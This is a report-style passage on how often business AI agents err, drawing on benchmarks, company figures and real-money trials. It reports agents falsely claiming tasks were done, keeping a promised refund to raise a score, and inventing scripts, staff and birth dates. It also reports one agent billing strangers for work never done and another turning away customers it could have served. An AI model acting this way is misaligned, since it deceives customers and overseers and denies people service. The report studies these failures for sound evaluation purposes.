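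Rates for automatic checks also need a stated total. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines coverage as the share of required checks that ran before their deadline. If each of the 120 commitments required a price check and a stock check, and the software ran every price check but only half of the stock checks in time, coverage would be 75%. Reporting the two types separately would show that the stock check, which would have stopped the bearings promise, ran in time for only half of the commitments. Coverage doesn't measure the quality of the checks.

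### How many cases are enough

If a company checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct cases in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. When a check finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this upper estimate. A wholesaler that makes 10,000 promises a year could therefore find no errors in a test of 300 and still break about 100 promises a year.

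Error rates estimated from a small number of errors are also imprecise. Bejgui calculates that 2 errors in 200 answers are compatible with a true rate between 0.3% and 3.6%. The same method gives a range of 0.7% to 2.1% for the 12 wrong commitments in 1,000 conversations.

Suppose the wholesaler changes its agent's instructions, and wrong commitments fall from 12 in one month's 1,000 conversations to 6 in the next month's 1,000. The drop could be due to chance. If each of the 18 errors was equally likely to occur in either month, a split at least this uneven would happen about 24% of the time. The wholesaler would need a longer trial to know whether the new instructions helped.

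Repeating the same tasks adds less information than testing new ones. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. If these runs were independent, the standard error of Claude Opus 5's success rate would be about 0.5 percentage points. They treat the 20 runs of each task as a group and report a standard error of 1.9 points. Likewise, 300 test questions that all depend on the same delivery page are closer to one test than to 300.

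### A human baseline

Whether 6% is a good error rate depends partly on how often people make errors in the same work. The agent makes service worse if the wholesaler's salespeople give wrong answers in 3% of conversations, but improves it if they do so in 10%. In Meta's test of HUMBR, the lawyers' drafts contradicted the source more often than the system's did.

A human baseline also depends on who is tested. Artificial Analysis cites baselines for the hardest GPQA questions of 65% correct for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts, even with web access. For the wholesaler, the relevant comparison is with the people who would otherwise answer its customers, working at their usual speed.

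The wholesaler could give its salespeople 300 questions from past conversations and mix their answers with the agent's, so that reviewers don't know who wrote which. It should have the same reviewers judge all the answers, and count abstentions and wrong commitments separately for the salespeople and the agent.

It should also run the comparison twice. In the first round, the salespeople would see only the records the agent can use, which would show whether they handle incomplete information better than the model. In the second, they would work as they normally do, able to check the order book and ask colleagues. If they make far fewer errors in the second round, giving the agent access to the order book would probably help more than improving the model.

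## Error rates in tests of business tasks

Before a wholesaler has its own agent's errors to count, it can look at benchmarks, which are published tests that give many models the same tasks. The best agents now complete about 98% of the tasks in one benchmark of office work, but only about half in a benchmark of customer service at a bank. Among leading models, the error rate therefore depends far more on the test than on the model.

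### Customer service with a written policy

The best-known tests of customer service are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The first version, released in June 2024, has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline, such as returning an order or changing a flight. The agent receives the shop's or airline's policy and tools for reading and changing its database. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent cannot see.

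*Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes how software grades each run. A run passes only if the final database exactly matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires. The software doesn't check the messages for false statements, so an agent could pass after recording a refund correctly but telling the customer the money would arrive a week earlier than it will.

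In 2024, GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks. In June 2025, Sierra added tasks at a telecom company, where the customer also has to carry out some of the steps. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks at the shop, the airline and the telecom company.

### When the agent has to find the policy

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the test much harder by not giving the agent the policy upfront. In this version, τ-Banking, the agent serves customers of an invented bank and has to look up the bank's rules in 698 documents. The documents also describe 51 tools that the agent cannot use until it has found them. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

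In one of the 97 tasks, a customer named Jordan Chen wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank refuses business accounts to anyone who has a closed account. It also opens savings accounts only for customers whose existing account is at least 14 days old, and closing the checking account would leave Chen with an account that is only 12 days old. An agent that follows Chen's order can't open either new account. To complete all four requests, the agent has to find both rules, which are in separate documents, and open the new accounts before closing the old ones.

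Shi and colleagues varied how much information the agents had. The table gives the share of runs that passed in March 2026.

| What the agent had | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in its context | about 12% (best models) |
| Tools for searching the documents | 25.5% (GPT-5.2) |
| Only the documents the task needed | 39.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

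Claude Opus 4.5 passed 24.7% of runs when it had to search for documents, and supplying exactly the right ones prevented only about a fifth of its failures. In the planning test by Tang and colleagues, supplying the missing facts prevented most failures. Those facts were short statements, such as that a truck had broken down. A bank policy has conditions, exceptions and effects on other policies, so an agent can have the whole text and still misapply it.

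Scores have risen since. Sierra reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which passed all four of its runs on 20.6% of the tasks. It made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2 (9.1 against 19.4), but it worded them more precisely and searched again when the customer brought up something new. Qwen3.8 Max currently leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so part of the gain over Sierra's figure could come from a different setup. It has also dropped the test from its overall index and may not have tested the newest models.

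Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and then grouped the explanations. The largest group they describe, about 23% of failures, consists of poor searches and unchecked assumptions. For example, a customer asks which account pays the highest referral bonus, and the agent assumes the customer means credit cards. In about 14.5% of failures, the agent misjudged how products affect one another. In about 5% it did things in the wrong order, and in about 4% it believed the customer without checking. One customer with several disputed charges said the bank had approved them all, and many agents paid out the credits even though the system still listed a dispute as under review.

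None of these groups is hallucination in the sense of inventing facts, and together they cover less than half of the failures. But the wholesaler faces a risk like the one posed by the customer who misreported the disputes, because its agent will deal with buyers who say a salesperson "already agreed" to a discount.

### Sales and customer records

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, published the CRMArena-Pro test in May 2025. It places the agent in a simulated company's Salesforce system with 19 kinds of task in sales, service and price quotation. The best agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks when the request came in one message, but only about 35% when they had to ask for the details over several messages. The models tested are more than a year old, so the drop is more informative than either rate. The drop fits the results of AM-Bench and LHAW, where agents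 with incomplete instructions often failed to ask for the missing information.

CRMArena-Pro also tests whether agents refuse requests for confidential information, such as another customer's data. Without special instructions, they almost never refused. Instructing them to protect confidential data helped, but often made them worse at their ordinary tasks. Disclosing a confidential price is a policy failure even when the price is correct, so a filter for false statements would miss it.

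### Actions in office software

Agents do best on short, clearly worded office tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) reran a 2024 test of 690 such tasks. The agent has 26 tools for reading and changing a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, a customer list and a project board. A run passes if all five end up in the correct state. If a run fails, the researchers record whether the agent did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person.

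| Model | Completed | Failed without harm | Did something harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The third column is calculated by subtraction. GPT-4 took an earlier version of the test, with older software around it. Harm has become much rarer, but it now makes up a larger share of failures. Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of the tasks and did harm in 1.9%, so about five in six of its failures were harmful, compared with fewer than half of GPT-4's. Styles and Miller's figures therefore don't support their conclusion that the strongest agents now "fail almost entirely in harmless ways".

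Some errors involve information that was easy to get. The search tools return at most five results, a limit given in their descriptions, but a model that received five calendar events assumed that there were no others. In another task, a user thought that a colleague named Dmitri might have overdue work and asked for a meeting with him if so. Dmitri had two tasks due that day and none overdue. The agent had this information but misapplied the condition and booked the meeting.

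Longer workflows are much harder for agents. Artificial Analysis and Zapier, which makes software that connects business applications, run AutomationBench-AA, a test of 657 workflows in finance, personnel, marketing, operations, sales and support. The agent has to discover how each simulated application works, and it scores zero on any workflow in which it breaks a rule. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of workflows, Claude Fable 5.1 in 32.1% and Claude Opus 5 in 28.3%.

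GPT-6 Astra's headline score was higher, at 68.5%, because the test gives partial credit. That score and its completion rate imply that it earned an average of 46% of the credit on workflows it didn't complete. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but a half-finished workflow can be worse for a business than an untouched one. If the wholesaler's agent sends an invoice but never reserves the goods, somebody has to notice the omission before the customer does.

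In Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of online office services. The agents started with little more than each service's name and web address, and had to find out which operations it offered. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, passing 76% of its runs, while Llama 4 Scout passed 29%. The models date from 2025 and most are small or inexpensive, so the record of their errors is more useful than their pass rates, which are a poor guide to the best current agents.

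### A task that failed for lack of documentation

In the Agent-Diff task "Organize Research Hub", the agent had to create a hub in Box, a file-storage service, and add the files from a folder to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no instructions for this feature and had probably never read any, because Box opened it to outside software in July 2025, after most of the tested models had finished training.

1. It listed the top-level folder.
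2. It listed the contents of the folder it needed.
3. It tried to add files to a "collection", an older Box feature, and received an empty response.
4. It listed the existing collections and found only one, "Favorites".
5. It reported that the task was complete.

The agent made two different mistakes. In step 3, it replaced a feature it didn't know with one it did, which was reasonable to try. But the empty response and the list in step 4 both indicated that the attempt had failed, and the agent reported success anyway. That was a hallucination, because the agent stated a specific outcome that its own evidence contradicted. It should have reported honestly that it had found the files but no way to create a hub.

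When Pysklo and colleagues gave the same model the Box documentation, it created the hub, found the folder, listed its files, added them all and checked the hub's contents. The documentation supplied the information whose absence had led to the first mistake. This run didn't test whether the model had become more honest, because nothing went wrong that it might have concealed.

The same pattern held across models. Documentation raised scores by an average of 19 points on hub tasks but only 3.4 points on other Box tasks, probably because the older features were already in the models' training data. The wholesaler's systems resemble the hub because no model has been trained on them. If the company replaces its returns software in March, an agent without the new manual may try the old procedure and then wrongly report that the return is done.

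### Invented facts and other failures

Agent-Diff is one of the few business tests that count hallucinations separately. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled the errors in 3,955 runs, about half of which included documentation. The table shows the share of runs with each kind of error, and a run can have several kinds.

| Kind of error | All nine models | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
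| Faulty reasoning | 53.6% | 32.0% | 86.5% |
| Wrong or made-up parameters | 43.3% | 24.1% | 80.9% |
| Hallucination | 36.8% | 12.3% | 61.7% |
| Part of the task left undone | 29.5% | 8.0% | 64.3% |
| Faulty code or format | 19.6% | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Wrong operation | 10.3% | 5.7% | 35.0% |

The 36.8% is not the share of failures that hallucination caused. On average, about 37% of runs failed but 53.6% contained faulty reasoning, so in many runs the agent recovered from a mistake. The hallucination rate also leaves out made-up IDs. Gemini 3 Flash's labels warrant some caution because it was also one of the nine models.

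Giving agents the right documentation lowered the share of runs with a hallucination by 21.2 percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 47% to 26%. The tasks and models stayed the same, so this is good evidence that missing information leads agents to invent things. But agents with the documentation still hallucinated in about a quarter of runs.

CAR-bench, which tests an in-car assistant, has separate tasks for this problem. Its rates don't carry over to business, but they show how much one model's reliability can vary with the type of task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all three attempts on 80% of the ordinary tasks, 48% of the tasks designed to provoke hallucination and 46% of those with an ambiguous request. A business test made up only of ordinary tasks would miss most of this weakness.

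The other tests mostly do not separate errors by cause. Only two of the 97 tasks in Shi and colleagues' test check whether agents invent an answer when the documents contain none. Styles and Miller report that models have almost stopped inventing email addresses. GPT-4 copied the pattern of a sample address in the tool's description, while current models look the address up. However, GPT-5.5 still sent one email to an invented address. A newer legal test run by Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. That rule would suit the wholesaler, because a quotation with one invented price should not get partial credit for the prices that are correct.

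### Running a shop and doing freelance work

Some tests measure money instead of errors. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs introduced in November 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro led the first results with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Several newer generations of models have appeared since.

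Tests that score agents by their bank balance measure errors poorly and can even reward them. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a simulated customer and then deliberately kept the money, which raised its score. A real shop would risk losing the customer and perhaps facing a claim for the refund, but the simulation had no penalty for either.

Profits are much harder to earn outside a simulation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets agents invent businesses and run them with real money. Its 15 online shops have made 12 sales in total, and each has lost between $18 and $503. These losses don't measure error rates, because the agents may have run some of the shops competently and still found no customers.

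The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

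This is the largest improvement on any of these tests, but 58.7% of projects still fall short. A project can fall short without containing false statements. A client might turn down a video because it looks amateurish, or a floor plan because a room is missing. The index is useful to a company deciding whether to hand over a whole project, but much less so to one whose agent answers customers.

### Recall without tools

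*AA-Omniscience*, the test of recall, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in the original paper of November 2025, at 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro, released soon afterwards, scored 13. Artificial Analysis gives the top score on the current version, 67, to Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave no full answer to the other 9%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to more than half. For Gemini 4 Carbon that share was only 4%, the lowest of any model, but its net score was also lower than Fable 5.2's. A business that needs broad knowledge might prefer Fable 5.2, while one that quotes prices would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon because it tends to decline instead of giving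 a wrong answer, as long as it also does so when it has tools, which this test doesn't measure.

The gain since the summer is probably real. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the previous version, which was easier. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gain, because 86 models scored about the same on the published and secret questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

### Whether tests overstate errors

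Defenders of agents argue that many recorded failures come from errors in the tests, and several audits support them. Styles and Miller corrected WorkBench's answer key and ran GPT-4 on both versions. It scored 49% with the old key and 57% with the new one, so about one in six of its original failures had come from the test. In one task, a user asked the agent to move a meeting back two hours, which would have broken the rule that no meeting may end after 6 p.m. The old key counted a correct refusal as a failure.

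Missing tools caused some of the other failures. In several WorkBench tasks, the agent had to assign a job to whoever had the fewest tasks. The search tool returned only five tasks at a time and no tool listed the staff, so no agent could have found the answer. Agent-Diff's main ranking has a milder form of the same problem because it tests agents without documentation, and few companies would install an agent that way. Supplying the documentation raised the average pass rate by 7 points.

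*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports a similar correction for a test of building data pipelines, which raised the success rate from 22.7% to 32.5%. In one case, the agent calculated a country's growth rate as 0.0441 and the answer key listed 4.41, although nobody had asked for a percentage. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that WebArena, a test of how well agents use websites, had rejected acceptable work in 5 of the 23 cases reviewed.

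Incomplete instructions can also lead to grading errors. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts that a language model had given on coding tasks and judged five wrong. In all five, the model had marked an agent as failing because it missed details that the task description never mentioned. Blaming the agent is unfair in a test where it has nobody to ask. In a business, though, customers often leave out details, and an agent that guesses them wrongly still has to redo the work.

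Correcting the errors in a test can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) rescored 16 agents that turn questions into database queries. Four agents scored lower, and the changes ranged from -7% to +31% relative to the old scores. One agent moved from 14th place to 5th. A company that had chosen the top agent on the old list might not have chosen the best one.

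Developers can also revise their own figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to almost five times, without any reported change to either model.

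Mistakes in an answer key matter most when agents are close to a perfect score. Claude Fable 5 failed only 16 of WorkBench's 690 tasks, so a few remaining mistakes could account for much of its error rate. Such mistakes matter less for τ-Banking, because the best score is only about half and two people who hadn't written the tasks confirmed that an agent could complete each one.

### Whether tests understate errors

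The opposite objection is that the simulated customers in these tests are too easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in the 165 original τ-bench tasks and kept the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent failed 36.4% of the time with people and as little as 22.2% of the time with simulated customers.

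Simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulated customers also seldom complained when the agent made a mistake.

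The 14-point difference is the largest that Zhou and colleagues found, but most general-purpose models produced higher pass rates than people did. The participants were paid to act out a script. They had no money at stake and might have been more patient than real customers, or less careful about details. Simulated customers also occasionally make the task harder. Shi and colleagues found that theirs had made a mistake serious enough to prevent success in 4 of 194 conversations.

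Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants disagreed with the software on 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures, which they judged successful, and on 33% of those it had marked as successes, which they judged to be failures or only partial successes. These figures imply that participants counted about 68% of conversations as successful, close to the software's 63.6%, but disagreed with it on nearly half of them.

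Customers can misjudge whether the agent handled a task correctly, because they can't see whether it changed the right record and may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. The software check doesn't detect a confusing or misleading explanation if the database ends up correct. The wholesaler needs both checks, because an agent can record an order correctly and still leave the customer wrongly believing that it will arrive on Friday.

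The information in these tests is also unusually tidy. WorkBench's inbox holds 500 emails and its calendar 300 events, and Styles and Miller expect real workplaces to be harder. The τ-Banking documents are more realistic, but Shi and colleagues generated them from a single structured database, partly to prevent accidental contradictions. They also made sure the documents contain everything each task requires. Some of the promotions have expired, but those notices are dated. Such a test doesn't include undated pages that are wrong or rules that only the warehouse staff know.

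Leaked tasks can also inflate agents' scores. In December 2025, one agent's results were removed from *TAU-bench Airline*, a public ranking hosted at Princeton, because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. WorkBench's tasks and answers have been online since 2024, and Styles and Miller say they cannot separate real progress from memorized answers.

The errors in the two directions are similar in size, at 8 to 10 points for the corrected answer keys and up to 14 for the simulated customers, but they don't cancel out because they come from different tests. Developers can also fix an answer key once, while every company has its own gaps in information. The second objection is more serious for the wholesaler. None of these tests contains its stock record with the reservations missing, so an agent that passes 98% of WorkBench could still promise the 400 bearings.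 The company could test for this by replaying 50 past orders with the records as they stood at the time and its salespeople playing the customers.

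## Error rates in live business use

No company appears to have published how often its agents make wrong promises to real customers. Companies and testers do publish figures on completed tasks, sales, losses or incidents. Errors affect all of these, but an agent can complete a task with a false figure in it, or lose money without telling anyone anything false.

The best figures cover every task of a given type that a company assigned to its agents. Trials with real money provide weaker evidence because observers watched the agents closely without counting their errors. Surveys and incident collections are weaker still because they include only what people noticed and chose to report.

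### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents, and the company estimates how often the agents succeed. Its latest estimates are in *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report that follows a September report of the same name. The table reproduces them from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

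| Work | Completed without human help | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% → 46% | March → October |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% → 35% | March → October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | August 1 to October 18 |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | August 1 to October 18 |

OpenAI was measuring its own product, and it didn't have people check every task. In September, OpenAI explained that an "agentic classifier", an AI system that sorts the agents' sessions, judged whether each task had succeeded. The classifier needed evidence of the true outcome, and OpenAI left uncertain cases out of its graphs. If, for example, 50 of 150 tasks were uncertain and 46 of the other 100 succeeded, the published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be from 31% to 64%. OpenAI updated its method for the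 November comparison, so some of these details may not apply to the table.

The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. The wholesaler's agent would also seem to improve if staff learned not to give it unclear orders.

### Uncompleted tasks and undetected errors

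Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, inverts the 25% figure and writes that agents "fail 75%" of complex coding tasks of this kind. But the tasks that agents didn't complete unaided may include some that took extra time without anyone relying on a wrong result. An engineer may have corrected the agent halfway and still got working code. The agent may have stopped and reported that it lacked access to a machine, or it may have written code that the engineer threw away after it crashed in testing.

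Undetected errors are more likely to be among the reported successes. Suppose the classifier marks every good result as a success, but also marks one in ten bad results as a success. A reported success rate of 46% would then mean that 40 of every 100 tasks had succeeded and 6 were failures counted as successes. About 13% of the reported successes would be wrong, and readers could not tell this from the success rate alone.

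How easily an error is noticed also depends on the task. Code that serves models tends to fail visibly, by crashing or returning nonsense. An agent that monitors a training run can fail silently if it misses a problem and reports that all is well. OpenAI's agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring as at writing this code, but their monitoring failures could still be more harmful.

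OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would imply an overall success rate of more than 70%. This is only a rough guess because the method changed, but it shows that many tasks not completed unaided may have succeeded with human help.

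OpenAI's mathematical work provides a rare public record of errors that got past the first check. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company released a set of results from an internal model on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The withdrawn manuscripts had all looked finished, and their faults came to light because OpenAI had published them for other people to examine, which does not happen with a wholesaler's emails.

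### Anthropic's measure of delegated work

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by how long a person would need to do them, so one 40-hour task counts as much as 40 one-hour tasks. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate.

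The 26% figure measures how much of the work the wholesaler's agent led, not how often it was right. The agent could lead a quarter of all quotations and get one in ten wrong, or one in a thousand. Claude may also overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make itself, as the supervisor in Anthropic's office shop seems to have done.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken software pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Businesses can use the same approach by letting an agent do work that is easy to undo and having a person make the decisions that are harder to undo.

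### Audits and field experiments

There is little independent evidence on error rates in customer service, although it would be more useful than either company's figures. No regulator or consumer body seems to have published an audit that estimates how often deployed business agents mislead customers. The Air Canada case settled what the airline owed one passenger but did not establish how many others had received the same wrong answer.

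An auditor could pose as a customer, ask an agent 300 questions and compare the replies with the company's policies. This would catch errors such as a wrong return period, but the auditor would also need access to the company's records to check whether a refund that the agent promised exists in the payment system.

A field experiment could randomly assign customers to an AI agent or a salesperson and have the same reviewers check the answers from both. Without random assignment, the agent might get mostly easy questions and look better than the people who handle the rest. The reviewers would have to judge whether each answer is correct rather than rely on the share of queries resolved, because a query counts as resolved even if the customer leaves satisfied with a confident wrong answer.

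### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace for the company's own staff that used random assignment. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings over Slack. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic notes that it does not think companies should use agents this way.

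The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic recorded the deals and prices and surveyed the participants. It did not count errors but mentions two.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agents relied on short interviews that often left out details, and they could not ask their owners follow-up questions, so this agent had no way to get the information it was missing. Another agent was arranging for its owner to spend a free day with a colleague's dog. It apologized for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic calls details like this confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The hallucination did no harm, and the outing took place.

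One bad purchase in 186 deals, a snowboard, gives an error rate of at least 0.5%. The error was discovered only because the snowboard's new owner recognized it at the exchange. Anthropic could have measured the error rate by comparing the conversations with the interviews, which would have shown whether an agent had, for example, described a scratched lamp as new or accepted less than its owner's lowest price.

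Anthropic ran the market four times at once, and only one run counted. In two of the other runs, it compared two models by giving each person an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When Opus sold an item in one run and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 from the same buyer.

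The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models, giving their deals average ratings of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. A company that judges its agent by customer satisfaction may therefore miss errors, because a wholesaler's customer who gets a worse price than the list allows may be perfectly happy with it.

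### Seven vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines that the company had installed at AI and technology firms by August 2025. The agents running them used six models, served more than 500 people and had made just over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' staff read almost every customer conversation, so they were in a good position to count false statements, but they published examples rather than a count.

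The agents occasionally gave customers false information, such as the wrong status for a special order. Andon Labs found that this could happen when the correct information no longer fit in the agent's context or when the agent did not check with a tool. Agents usually apologized and corrected themselves when someone objected, but this does little to help customers who have no reason to object.

Some agents invented further details when questioned about a false statement. An agent running on GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and stop just before payment. The script did not exist, but when the employee asked for details, the agent gave its name and a list of its inputs. Another agent, running on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team. When asked for the members' names, it noted in its written reasoning that it should not fabricate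 real names, then made up four. Andon Labs says nearly all the apparent deception it found involved an agent inventing something to please a customer. It also acknowledges that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness.

Neither of these inventions is known to have cost the business money. The most expensive episode in the report did not start with an invention. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

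Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, about three and a half times the combined sales of all seven machines. Most of the loss was only on paper, because the customer would have had to find something to spend the credit on, and the agent later canceled orders from the promotion. A filter for false statements would not have flagged the sale, because both sides understood the terms. The agent did make a false statement later, when it warned Andon Labs that it might go bankrupt and described the customer's $1,000 as a major cash injection, although the customer had paid no cash.

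An error rate from the trial would be hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. The customers were mostly AI and technology workers, who tried to trick the agents several times a day at each site, so the agents probably made more errors than they would with ordinary buyers. On the other hand, Andon Labs could have missed some errors, because it used other models to read the agents' messages and tool calls in short stretches, which often had too little context to verify a statement.

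People stopped some errors before they reached outsiders. One agent wrote an email to MIT about licensing new algorithms for a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget, but a human reviewer blocked it. A count of errors that reached outsiders would omit this one, even though the agent made it.

*Fortune*'s journalists tested an agent called Vendo in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that when it faced dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it had not. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time, so a count of missed deliveries would not have revealed these errors.

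### Agents with their own businesses

For its December 2026 benchmark, Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), Andon Labs had three current models start five online businesses each. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business ran for 77 hours with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and a browser. Each had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and send no unsolicited messages.

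| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Conduct that Faisal reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | Turned away customers it could have served |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | Refused to enter a false birth date |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | Twice entered made-up birth dates; promised things it did not yet have |

Astra came first because it lost the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. This was an error, because it could have served some of them in time, but it misled nobody. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought Astra based its conclusion that doing nothing was most profitable more on pessimism than on data. A wholesaler's sales agent that reasoned the same way would have no errors on its record, but it would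 also have no customers.

The losses are a poor measure of honesty or accuracy. Claude's business selling funeral programs had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses, $338, and also the largest loss, $503 by Andon Labs' figures. Faisal attributes Claude's losses to heavy advertising. All 12 sales came through Google ads, and 1.7% of clicks led to purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

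Gemini's invented birth dates may have had no consequences during the trial, but a service could later check the date and close the account. Gemini's promises to customers are closer to the wholesaler's problem with the bearings, since it promised things it didn't have. Faisal doesn't say how many such promises it made. With 12 sales in total, any rate of errors per customer would be extremely uncertain.

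Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which the gap between lost money and false statements was even wider. The company gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done.

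Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. The seven agents spent a total of about $360 on real transactions and $2,800 on running the models, so the false invoices had little effect on the losses. If some of the strangers had paid, Qwen would have looked like the most successful of the seven. The instruction to make as much money as possible probably encouraged the false invoicing, and a business with more careful instructions should expect less of it.

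Even the amount of money lost depends on which costs are counted. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand an iPhone app's business. The headline loss is $447, but the agent's cash fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, so the rest must be other costs. Bottleneck Labs also says the agent lied, but its summary of the results gives figures for tool calls, users and dollars and doesn't include the number of lies.

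### Surveys

Surveys can show whether people find agents useful, but they are a poor way to measure errors. OpenAI asked 101 people about a hypothetical trade, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. In interviews for the same report, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". These answers are compatible because people may value an agent highly even if it makes many mistakes, as long as they can catch them.

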